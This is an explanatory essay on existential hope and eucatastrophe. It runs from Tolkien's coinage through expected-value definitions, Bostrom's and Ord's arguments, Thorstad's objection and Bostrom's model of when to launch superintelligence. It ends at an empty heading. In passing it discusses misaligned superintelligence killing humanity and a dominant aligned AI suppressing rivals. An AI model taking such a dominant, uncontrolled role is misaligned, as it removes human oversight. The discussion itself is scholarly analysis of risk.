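# Existential hope: what the best outcomes of AGI contribute to arguments about its risks

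## What existential hope and eucatastrophe mean

An existential eucatastrophe is an event after which humanity's future is worth far more than it was before, and existential hope is the chance of such an event. The Oxford researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord introduced both terms in 2015 as opposites of existential catastrophe and existential risk, which philosophers already used for the worst things that could happen to humanity: extinction or an inescapable worldwide dictatorship. Writers on the subject now mostly focus on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, as the event that could bring either outcome. They disagree about how much the possible good should count when deciding what to do about the danger, and some of that disagreement comes from the definitions.

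### Tolkien's word

J. R. R. Tolkien coined the word "eucatastrophe" in his essay *On Fairy Stories*. The essay grew out of a lecture he gave at St Andrews in March 1939, and he published a revised version in 1947, as the Tolkien scholar Verlyn Flieger recounts in her article of the same name for the Tolkien Estate. Tolkien thought tragedy was the highest form of drama and the happy ending the highest form of fairy tale, but he could find no English word for the opposite of tragedy. So he added the Greek "eu-", meaning good, to "catastrophe", which in its classical sense means a sudden turn. In one of his examples of such a turn, from a story by Andrew Lang, a company of knights comes back to life and cheers the prince.

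For Tolkien, the happy turn must be a grace, "never to be counted on to recur", so nobody in the story can plan on it. Sorrow and failure also have to be real possibilities, since otherwise there is no deliverance to be glad of. Flieger makes the same point about the reader, who must believe that disaster is close. Tolkien says the turn denies only "universal final defeat", and he admits that much evidence points toward such a defeat. He was writing as a Christian, and he called the birth of Christ the eucatastrophe of human history, which is a statement of faith and of little use for forecasting.

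The modern concept still requires real danger, but it mostly drops the warning against counting on a turn for the better, because Cotton-Barratt and Ord want people to look for one.

### From extinction to expected value

Most of the four-page report *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) deals with what should count as a catastrophe. Eucatastrophe, the good event, comes up only late in the report.

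Cotton-Barratt and Ord want a definition of existential catastrophe that isn't limited to extinction. Defining it as an event that ends the existence of our descendants is easy to understand, but seems to pick out the wrong event in their Example A. In that story, a totalitarian regime takes control of the earth and watches people so closely that no rebellion can start. It lasts for thousands of years. Then a supervolcano throws up enough ash to stop agriculture for decades, and no humans survive. Under the extinction definition, the catastrophe is the eruption rather than the takeover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord want to date it to the takeover, because by the time of the eruption humanity had had no prospects for millennia and something was going to end it sooner or later.

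Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, had already defined it to include cases like this. The definition in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) covers any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Cotton-Barratt and Ord work from his very similar 2013 wording, which handles Example A well because the potential was lost when the regime took power.

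Their Example B is the same except that humanity has a slight chance of escaping some day. If the takeover no longer counts as an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out exactly the kind of event that people should be trying to prevent. If it still counts, and humanity then escapes and recovers, a supposedly permanent loss turns out to have been temporary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord trace the problem to the idea that humanity either has its potential or has lost it, whereas the regime in Example B removes most of it but not all.

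They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. A lottery ticket with a one in four chance of paying 100 pounds, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 25 pounds. In principle, the expected value of humanity's future can be calculated the same way, but nobody knows how valuable or how probable the possible outcomes are.

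To see how this deals with Example B, suppose that the future of a free humanity is worth 100 units and a future spent entirely under the regime is worth 0.1. Suppose also that the chance of escape is 1 percent, the figure that *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) uses in a similar story. Just after the takeover, the expected value of the future is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 1.1.

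| Event | Expected value before | Expected value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regime takes over | 100 | 1.1 | −98.9 |
| Humanity escapes | 1.1 | 100 | +98.9 |
| The last chance of escape disappears | 1.1 | 0.1 | −1.0 |

The takeover destroys almost 99 percent of the expected value, so it is a catastrophe on the day it happens, whatever comes later. Escape is the eucatastrophe, a gain of the same size that multiplies what humanity can expect about ninety times over. If escape becomes impossible instead, humanity loses nine tenths of the little expected value it had left, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord count as another existential catastrophe. That classification depends on life under the regime being nearly worthless. If the captive future were worth 2 units instead of 0.1, losing the chance of escape would reduce the total from about 3 to 2, which is still bad but is a loss of a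 third rather than most of what remained.

For the people living under the regime, existential hope is the 1 percent chance, and nobody would call them optimists for having it. In his post *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, Anders Sandberg, a colleague of the two people who wrote the report, says that an optimist thinks good things are likely, while a hopeful person can see overwhelming problems and still hope that something will get people through. He also borrows the philosopher Jayne Waterworth's distinction between hope that has some idea of how the thing might come about, such as hope of fixing climate change, and hope for something merely possible, such as one day resurrecting the dead. He thinks existential hope can be of the first kind, because people can affect the future to some extent and have improved their own situation before.

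### Whose probabilities, and whose values

A definition based on expected value depends on where the probabilities come from, and readers objected to this almost at once. One of the two authors had announced the report on the discussion site LessWrong, in a post also called *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. Some commenters there imagined a comet heading for Earth without anyone knowing. When astronomers discover it, everyone's expectations collapse. Under the definition, the discovery therefore looks like the catastrophe, which people could prevent by not looking at the sky.

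The author replied that the report specifies objective probabilities for this reason. The comet was already coming, so discovering it did not change the objective odds. He suggested that an objective probability is something like an average over many hypothetical observers, but conceded that he had not worked the account out, and told the doubters to imagine an outsider who is well informed but not perfectly informed. That is good enough for comets but less helpful for AGI, where well-informed people offer very different odds.

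Another commenter thought that the definition only shifts the difficulty to defining "value". He pointed out that for Christians, proof that the story of Jesus was a hoax might count as an existential catastrophe. The author accepted most of this. The report deliberately leaves "value" open, to mean whatever we care about and want in the world, and he thought it right that people with different moral views should sometimes disagree about which events are catastrophes. Some critics doubt that the definition is that open. *Democratising Risk* calls Bostrom's original definitions "techno-utopian" and says that the versions based on expected value are very similar.

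Sandberg found a more technical problem. If the value of the future has no upper limit, and enormously valuable outcomes are not improbable enough, expected value may be infinite or undefined, and "a large fraction of expected value" is then meaningless. He proposes comparing the whole range of outcomes each prospect offers. One prospect is better than another if, for every level of value, it has at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some levels a higher one. This test doesn't require averages, but it leaves many pairs of prospects unranked because neither passes against the other.

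These problems don't rule out using the term, but calling an event an existential eucatastrophe commits a writer to a view of what is good and a view of the odds. People who reject either view can reject the label without contradicting themselves.

### The good event

An existential eucatastrophe is the mirror image of an existential catastrophe. It is an event that leaves the future with "much more expected value" than it had before. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the world has probably seen at least one, the origin of life, which may have raised the value of the planet's future from very little to a great deal. They also count multicellular life and intelligence, but only to the extent that these were not inevitable.

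The proviso matters because an event that was bound to happen adds nothing to the expected value of the future, which included it all along. The report's general case is the "great filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for a step so improbable that very few planets get past it on the way to an advanced civilization. Suppose the chance of passing is one in a thousand, and the future is worth 100 units to those who pass and nothing to those who fail. Expected value is then 0.1 before the filter and 100 after it. If the chance of passing had been 99 percent, success would have raised expected value only from 99 to 100, too small a change to need a special word. The rise is large only when failure was likely, which fits Tolkien's demand that disaster be believable.

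These examples are eucatastrophes that have already happened, whereas Bostrom, in an interview with Global Policy, described existential risk as something that has never happened in all of human history. The contrast gives little reason for comfort, because life and intelligence arose before human history began, and there is anyone to count such successes only on planets where they occurred.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord partly concede that the concept of eucatastrophe isn't new. Bostrom defines existential catastrophe relative to the best future humanity could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe, and anyone working to prevent existential catastrophes already had a reason to seek eucatastrophes. They defend the concept on the grounds that people think more easily about events than about things that don't happen. If life might have arisen on a planet but never did,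 one can call that an existential catastrophe lasting billions of years, but it is much clearer to say that a eucatastrophe failed to occur.

This defence is modest but reasonable. The two ways of talking may imply the same ranking of outcomes and still lead people to look for different projects. Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguish people who try to identify and avert particular threats from people who steer towards a world that is well prepared for whatever comes, and say the second group is seeking to increase existential hope. Greaves finds the link between good preparation and eucatastrophe obscure, and the early examples support her. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *increasing existential hope as an effective cause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed more long-term governance and a society in which it is normal to care about avoiding suffering. He added that the benefit of the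 governance might come from lower existential risk once it was in place, in which case seeking the good and avoiding the bad are nearly the same activity.

### Why "hope"

The name "existential hope" was a compromise, because English has "risk" for the chance of something bad but no good word for the chance of something good. Cotton-Barratt explained in the comments on the forum post that earlier drafts used only "existential eucatastrophe", until someone pointed out that hardly anybody knows the word and that most people would see "catastrophe" in it and assume it meant something bad. He and Ord wanted a term that gave roughly the right impression.

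One reader objected that "existential hope" sounds like the opposite of existential despair, as if it belonged to existentialism, the philosophy concerned with how a person finds meaning in life. "Existential risk" had struck him the same way, and given the chance to start again he would have said "astronomical risks" and "astronomical benefits". Cotton-Barratt admitted that he hadn't spotted the problem, but he didn't think it was serious enough to abandon the term. Other readers in the thread suggested "existential dream", "existential opportunity" and "existential profit". The objection to "dream" was that it doesn't sound like something you can increase or decrease. Existential hope in the 2015 sense can increase or decrease because it is a probability. Everyday hope is a state of mind, so a person's mood doesn't show how much existential hope there is.

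### How friendly AI became the standard candidate

Many things could in principle be eucatastrophes. Greaves lists space settlement, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI as future candidates, citing Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) for the last. AI has since displaced the others in discussions of the topic, and explaining why requires a few more terms.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest. AGI could lead to one. If people can build a machine about as capable as themselves, that machine might build a better one, and so on, and the process could accelerate into an "intelligence explosion". Whether this would be good depends on what the resulting system pursues. An AI is aligned if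 it reliably pursues what its developers or humanity intend. "Friendly AI" is an older term for much the same aim, applied to a superintelligence designed to safeguard humanity and its values.

Such a system appeals partly because it might deliver the other items on the list. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post suggested that friendly AI could lead to running human minds on computers, which might end death and pain, and to automating all the labour that a comfortable life requires. Someone replied that these would raise expected value massively in the medium term, but that their effect on the long run was less clear, because humanity would expect to develop them at some point anyway. The earlier proviso about inevitability applies here, as it does to much of what people hope for from AI. A cure that arrives twenty years early matters enormously to the patients, but it need not change the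 expected value of the whole human future very much.

A superintelligence might also remove other threats to humanity. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how people argue about AI risk, contains six versions of this argument from five speakers. They argue that humanity faces nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, that advanced AI could identify and neutralize these threats, and that AI is therefore more likely to save humanity from destroying itself than to destroy it. The premises may well be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. It depends on how likely AI is to prevent a catastrophe compared with how likely it is to cause one, and we can't infer the second from what AI could do about pathogens.

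That danger is the other part of the explanation. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could do as much harm as a friendly one could do good, so its arrival would sharply raise or lower the expected value of the future. Space settlement has no obvious risk of comparable scale. The good outcome is also not assured. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, considered the idea that a friendly superintelligence could guarantee humanity a promising future, and argued that from a physicist's point of view, where everything is an arrangement of particles, this might be even harder than it appears. The hope has since spread well beyond specialists, helped by the essays of Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.

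Existential hope and existential risk were linked from the start. The LessWrong announcement, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI safety, as an example of people reducing existential risk. It added in brackets that if the institute meant to build a safe AI, it was also seeking existential hope. One commenter was concerned about this. He expected the creation of AI to be the main point at which anyone could influence the long-term future, and thought people should then cooperate and settle for an outcome that is good enough, "rather than quibble and all try to create personal eucatastrophes". He wasn't sure that the new terminology helped. The reply was that paying attention only to the risks might lead people to work only on the risks, when they would do better to aim for some good intermediate state of the world.

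## The size of the possible future as a reason for caution

Some of the people who expect most from AGI are also among the most reluctant to see anyone build it soon. They reason that an existential catastrophe would deprive humanity of everything it could otherwise have had, so the better the possible future, the worse it would be to lose it. Waiting would sacrifice much less, because a good future that starts late would keep most of its value. They conclude that safety should come before speed, even if disaster is fairly unlikely. This reasoning depends on the future being very long, and the most serious objection to it is that a species in great danger can't expect a long future.

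### Bostrom's exchange rate

The best-known version begins as an argument for hurrying. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, points out that stars are burning with nobody using their energy, and he estimates how many worthwhile lives that energy could support. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. With advanced nanotechnology, a computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations a second, and he thinks simulating enough of its surroundings to give it normal experiences would add little.

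10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per mind = 10³⁸ minds

If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom converts to roughly 10²⁹ a second. He also gives a lower estimate for readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person. It assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, and the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

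Bostrom thinks a utilitarian, who wants the total amount of well-being to be as large as possible, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". The utilitarian also seems to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology, but Bostrom thinks reducing the risk matters more because humanity might never settle space at all. Anything people do today could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades, whereas galaxies last for billions of years. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he values a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk at more than ten million years of delay.

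The enormous number of possible lives doesn't affect this comparison between delay and extinction. Both waste the same number of lives per second, so the number cancels out and only the length of the future matters. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* plots the value of humanity at each moment, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. A delay removes a thin strip of that area, while extinction removes everything after the date it happens. The number of lives matters only when someone compares preventing extinction with a different kind of good deed, such as curing a disease.

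Bostrom says people who aren't utilitarians can accept the argument too. They may think a good life needs friendship or noble character as well as pleasure. But they have to agree, at least roughly, that one person's welfare doesn't count for less just because many other people are happy, and that a benefit isn't worth less just because it comes later.

The conclusion changes on a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. If nobody now alive will see the settlement of space, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of them, a loss Bostrom puts in the same range as those from poverty and disease. But he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of breakthroughs that keep some living people alive long enough to benefit below 1 percent. Those people would have a great deal to lose from a catastrophe, but also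 from waiting, since they might die of old age first. Bostrom returned to that trade-off in a 2026 paper.

According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, people who use the term now usually mean the loss from a future that fails or goes wrong, rather than the loss from delay. Bostrom thought the first kind of loss mattered more.

### Safety first, the rest later

Bostrom introduced maxipok, his rule of thumb for putting safety first, in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks* and restated it in 2013. As Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes it, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule is easy to follow because nobody has to work out what the best future would look like. It also treats mediocre and magnificent survival as equal successes, which makes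 sense only if humanity will nearly always do well once it avoids catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) reject that assumption in *Against Maxipok*. Other critics worry that a large enough future seems to excuse almost any harm in the present.

Bostrom applied the same priorities to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Near the end he compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb. A sensible child would put it down and fetch an adult, but there are many children, each within reach of a trigger, and no adult to fetch. The book still ends hopefully, pairing the reduction of existential risk with a "compassionate and jubilant use" of the resources humanity could reach in the universe.

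Ord gives a fuller account of what there is to lose. In *The Precipice* (2020), he argues that humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself while its wisdom has "grown only falteringly, if at all". He contrasts this with the potential of a species that is only about 200,000 years old. Ord writes that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for millions of generations and for an end to disease, poverty and injustice. If people reach other stars, they could have trillions of years and billions of worlds. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom*, Ord also considers how good each life could be and what kinds of achievement might become possible. None of this requires simulated minds, and even a few hundred million years on Earth would make a century's delay seem trivial by comparison.

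Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one caused by misaligned AI at about one in ten. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers come next, at about 3 percent each. He thinks there is roughly an even chance that AI able to outperform people at almost every task will arrive this century, so his figure implies a risk of about one in five if it does. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that these numbers show only the right order of magnitude. He also says that someone who put the AI risk at one in a hundred should still treat it as a key global priority, which fits an argument that rests mainly on the size of the stakes.

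Ord thinks humanity should first reach what he calls existential security, a condition in which the total risk is low and institutions keep it low. In the opening of his book, quoted in *Ord on the precipice that faces us*, he calls for "the kind of society that will never pose such risks to itself again". People would then begin a "long reflection", taking as long as they need to work out what sort of future would be best, and only afterward commit to one. By Bostrom's exchange rate, this delay is acceptable, because even a thousand years of thinking uses up very little of a future that lasts for hundreds of millions of years. Building a superintelligence in a hurry and giving it fixed goals would skip the reflection.

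This kind of caution can lead people to support a ban. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for a worldwide agreement to stop its development. Yet they appear to want superintelligence eventually, built by somebody who knows how. Yudkowsky spent years working on how to build a friendly superintelligence, and he wrote a long series of essays on what would make life in a far better future worth living. Both men have suggested that people with enhanced intelligence might one day solve the problems that defeat today's researchers. They disagree with the companies now building AI largely about the odds of success, and much less about its value.

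### Thorstad's objection

Bostrom's exchange rate assumes that if humanity survives the present danger, it can expect to last a billion years. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether pessimists are entitled to that assumption. He considers people who believe both that existential risk is very high, say 20 percent this century, and that the best ways of reducing it are astronomically valuable. He argues that high risk usually weakens the case for prevention, although most people think it strengthens it.

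He starts with a simple model. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If existential risk is 20 percent per century, the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century, but if the risk is 0.1 percent, the future is worth almost a thousand times as much.

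Now suppose that someone reduces the risk in this century by a fraction f, so that it falls from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century goes up by f × r. Surviving it secures the century's own value, v, plus the expected value of everything afterwards, v(1 − r)/r, and those two add up to v/r. The benefit is therefore

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The risk has cancelled out. Halving it is worth half a century's value whether the danger was large or small.

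| Risk per century | After halving this century's risk | Rise in the chance of survival | Value of surviving this century | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10 points | 5v | 0.5v |
| 2% | 1% | 1 point | 50v | 0.5v |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1 points | 500v | 0.5v |

In this model, pessimists have more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth no more than one century of value. That is still a great deal, but an action that reduces the risk by a trillionth is worth only a trillionth of a century's value, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

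The comparison gets worse for pessimists if we measure the reduction in percentage points, as Bostrom does. At a constant risk of 20 percent, one point is worth 0.01 × 5v = 0.05v, or five years of human existence at its present level. Bostrom judged the same reduction to be worth a delay of ten million years. The two figures differ because they rest on different assumptions about later centuries. For humanity to expect a billion more years, the risk would have to average about one in ten million per century.

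Thorstad then relaxes the model to see whether pessimists about risk can still place a high value on reducing it. He first lets the value of each century grow, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, or a hundred times if the growth is quadratic. If the risk is 20 percent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v with linear growth and 4.5v with quadratic growth. If the risk is 0.2 percent, the same cut is worth 50v and 49,950v. Growth therefore raises the value of reducing risk in both cases, but far more when the risk is low. Separately, he supposes that people today can lower the risk in every century at once, but this doesn't help the pessimists much either. Permanently reducing a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of a century.

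### How much the assumptions matter

Commenting on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the argument, one reader objected that it was strange to assume a constant risk for a growing civilization. It should be harder to kill 10²⁰ people than 10¹⁰, especially once some of them live too far apart for a single disaster to reach them all. Thorstad replied that in most models eventual extinction is certain unless the risk keeps falling, exponentially or faster, and falls quickly enough. This overstates what is required. Humanity has some chance of lasting forever if each century's risk is below 100 percent and the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite number. A risk that falls with the inverse square of elapsed time meets the second condition. Thorstad's broader point holds, because anyone making the objection still has to explain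 why the risk would keep falling.

The same commenter objected to the growth rates. A civilization that used even a small share of the sun's energy might produce a billion times as much value per century as ours does, and growth to that level might be sudden and then stop. Thorstad replied that he hadn't considered growth of this shape and invited the commenter to work it out. Suppose that the jump comes after five centuries and that the risk stays at 20 percent per century. If humanity gets through this century, it still has about a one in three chance of surviving the next five, and reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth more than 30 million times the value of the present century. High risk therefore undermines the astronomical estimates only if growth is gradual or late. Thorstad himself says that rapid expansion into space would have to begin soon to help the pessimist,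 and AGI is the usual reason for expecting that it might.

Another reply appeals to uncertainty about the risk itself. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Expected value is an average, and the long futures dominate it. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to stay at 20 percent per century forever or at one in a million per century forever, she should value the future at about 500,000 centuries, nearly all of it from the second possibility. A pessimist about this century can therefore keep most of the future's expected value, as long as she doesn't claim to know that the danger will continue in later centuries.

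### If the danger is temporary

Most pessimists say that it won't. Carl Sagan, the astronomer, described a "time of perils" in which a species acquires dangerous technology before it has learned to limit its use, and either destroys itself or comes through to safety. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the astronomical value of reducing risk. In his model the danger stays at 20 percent for a number of centuries and then drops to a much lower level for good. These are his figures for the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth:

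| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The argument from the size of the future requires the danger to be short and the safety afterwards to be very great. Thorstad asks readers to imagine a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of one weekend, with a long and happy life to follow if they survive. It would make sense to spend a lot on surviving Saturday. If the same risk applied every day for a year, surviving Saturday would matter little, because you would almost certainly die before the year ended.

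Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting the period of danger to be short and finds none of them sufficient. The first is that humanity may become wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope, but neither explains how much wiser or how soon. Ord counts unity among the virtues of a civilization. If every country merged into a single actor, a country with 5 percent of the world's population would have twenty times as many people to protect, while China and India, with more than 15 percent each, would have less than seven times as many. Thorstad thinks the pessimist needs a far bigger change than that. The second reason is economic. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety because they have more to lose and less use for extra consumption. Thorstad answers that the dangers pessimists fear most come from new technology and only indirectly from consumption, and that safety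 research can itself be dangerous. For example, a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also send them towards it. The third reason is space settlement, which would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risks at only one in ten thousand this century, and a few colonists on Mars would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

Commenters on the forum disagreed about the burden of proof. One argued that the risk must have been low for most of history, or humanity wouldn't be here, so if it is high now, a return to low risk should surprise us no more than a permanent rise. Another replied that a short period of danger followed by lasting safety is only one possibility, and that the risk could also swing up and down or change at random. The first conceded that he had overlooked the swings. Neither thought such abstract arguments could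 settle much without looking at the technology itself.

### Whether the AI reply is circular

The remaining reason, and the one that matters most for AGI, is that aligned AI might end the danger by removing the other threats to humanity, as several speakers in *Why They Disagree* argue, and by stopping anyone from building a hostile rival. Thorstad sets this reason aside in a footnote as too large for his paper. Because many pessimists expect AGI within decades, aligned AI would also fit the short timetable that wisdom and space settlement can't meet.

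The argument that an AI catastrophe is important to prevent because the future could be very long assumes only that later centuries would be safe if people managed to build aligned AI. A pessimist can accept this while thinking that they will probably fail. The argument can look circular because it seems to assume that AI will keep the future safe, which is exactly what the pessimist doubts. Similarly, the years of life that a patient would gain from a successful operation are a reason to make a dangerous operation safer, even if nobody assumes that it will succeed.

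The argument becomes circular again if "aligned" changes its meaning partway through. *Charting the precipice*, David Bernard's report for Rethink Priorities, a research organization that compares ways of doing good, divides the argument into 18 premises. In the version he examines, aligned AI is harmless to humanity "by definition". But an AI that reliably does what its developers intend might still serve a dictator, drift from its goals over the centuries, or be unable to prevent a war between great powers. Bernard treats each of these as a separate question, along with whether there are dangers that nobody has thought of yet. If "aligned" means only that the AI does what its makers want, people have a better chance of building it, but lasting safety doesn't follow. If it means that the AI stays trustworthy forever and can deal with every other threat, safety does follow, but the chance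 of building it is lower. An argument assumes its conclusion if it uses the first meaning to estimate the chance of success and the second to estimate the value of success.

The argument isn't circular if it is used consistently, but the evidence for it is thin. Rethink Priorities cites *AGI and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, for the claim that a dominant aligned AI could probably resist challenges from misaligned ones, and calls such claims speculative. Bernard also asks how much surveillance people would have to accept in return. To illustrate, he supposes that all 18 premises are necessary and independent. Someone who gives each premise a 75 percent chance should then give the whole argument only a 0.56 percent chance. He warns against taking the figure seriously, because the premises are connected and some may be unnecessary.

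Even 0.56 percent might be enough, though. If the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is one in ten million per century, then by Thorstad's formula a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth about 160,000 centuries. Multiplying that by 0.56 percent still leaves about 900 centuries. The dispute is then partly about how to make decisions, since some people will stake everything on a small chance of an enormous gain and others consider that fanatical.

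The AI reply also creates a problem for those who use it to argue for caution, because it makes waiting riskier. If only aligned AI can end the danger, every year without it is another year of exposure to the other risks. Ord's odds imply a risk of about 7 percent per century from causes other than AI. Suppose that risk stays level until aligned AI removes it, and that AGI built now would bring catastrophe one time in five, as his figures imply. Reducing the chance of catastrophe from AGI by one percentage point then justifies about 18 years of delay, and halving it justifies about 170. These estimates are rough, as are the odds behind them, but they are far below Bostrom's ten million years. People who think disaster much more likely can justify a far longer wait. If waiting reduced the chance of catastrophe from nine in ten to one in ten, the same calculation would allow about 3,000 years,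 which is ample for the kind of ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, but not for a permanent one.

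## How much risk the benefits to people now alive would justify

The people who would die while humanity waited for AGI are a negligible share of everyone who might live over billions of years. But about 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) calculates how long to wait if only people now alive count, a person-affecting view that "Astronomical Waste" treated as secondary. Under many starting assumptions, the best wait is a few months or years. Under some, it is best to launch immediately, even if the launch would probably kill everyone. Giving even modest weight to later generations changes these results a great deal.

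### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares humanity, deciding whether to build superintelligence, to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. Surgery brings a much larger chance of dying on the operating table and, if it succeeds, many more years in better health. The patient could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die first. Bostrom rejects other writers' comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette because people who refuse to build it are still going to die.

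Yudkowsky and Soares warn that superintelligence would kill everyone. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, and that most people who ever lived are already dead. In the copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on his website, he calls it "clear" that people now alive have a higher life expectancy if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the version he posted on LessWrong, he calls this "plausible".

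### The break-even risk

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people now alive have an average of 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of such people die each year, and someone who faced that risk every year would live for about 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

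(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If AI added only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing proved hard to stop, the same calculation with 60 in place of 1,400 would give a break-even risk of about 33 percent. The model assumes that AI can deliver long life, but whether it could is a separate question.

The general condition also allows for life getting better or worse:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

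m₀ is the chance that a person dies in any given year before AGI, and m₁ is the same chance after a successful launch. When the yearly risk is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. The weights q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after AGI. Never launching gives each person q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years. Launching gives each person q₁/m₁ with probability 1 − x, and the condition holds when launching gives more on average.

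| Life expectancy after AGI | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

These percentages compare launching now with never launching, so they don't show that launching now is better than waiting until it is safer. A patient might accept a 97 percent chance of dying in an operation if it were the only one he would ever be offered, but he should still wait if a safer one will be available next year.

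### How long to wait for safety research

Bostrom next supposes that safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting another year then makes the launch safer, but one person in forty dies before it happens. His assumptions imply that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

where s is the rate of safety progress, compounded continuously (a fall of 10 percent a year makes s about 0.105). With no progress s is zero, and the formula gives the 97 percent of the simple model. The starting risk doesn't appear in the formula. It affects only how long the risk takes to fall that far. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column comes from the formula.

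| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

This table has 31.4 years where the paper has 14.3. A commenter who programmed the model noticed the error, and the formula confirms the correction.

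Very slow and very fast progress in safety research both favour an early launch. If the research achieves almost nothing, waiting for it is pointless, and if it works quickly, the wait is short. A high starting risk combined with slow but worthwhile progress favours a long wait.

The table's recommendations are less reckless than the 97 percent figure suggests, since a pessimist who expects steady progress would wait for years under them. But she would stop waiting while the danger was still large. At 10 percent progress a year, she would launch with a 19 percent chance that everyone dies, which is slightly higher than the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette.

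### Discounting and better lives

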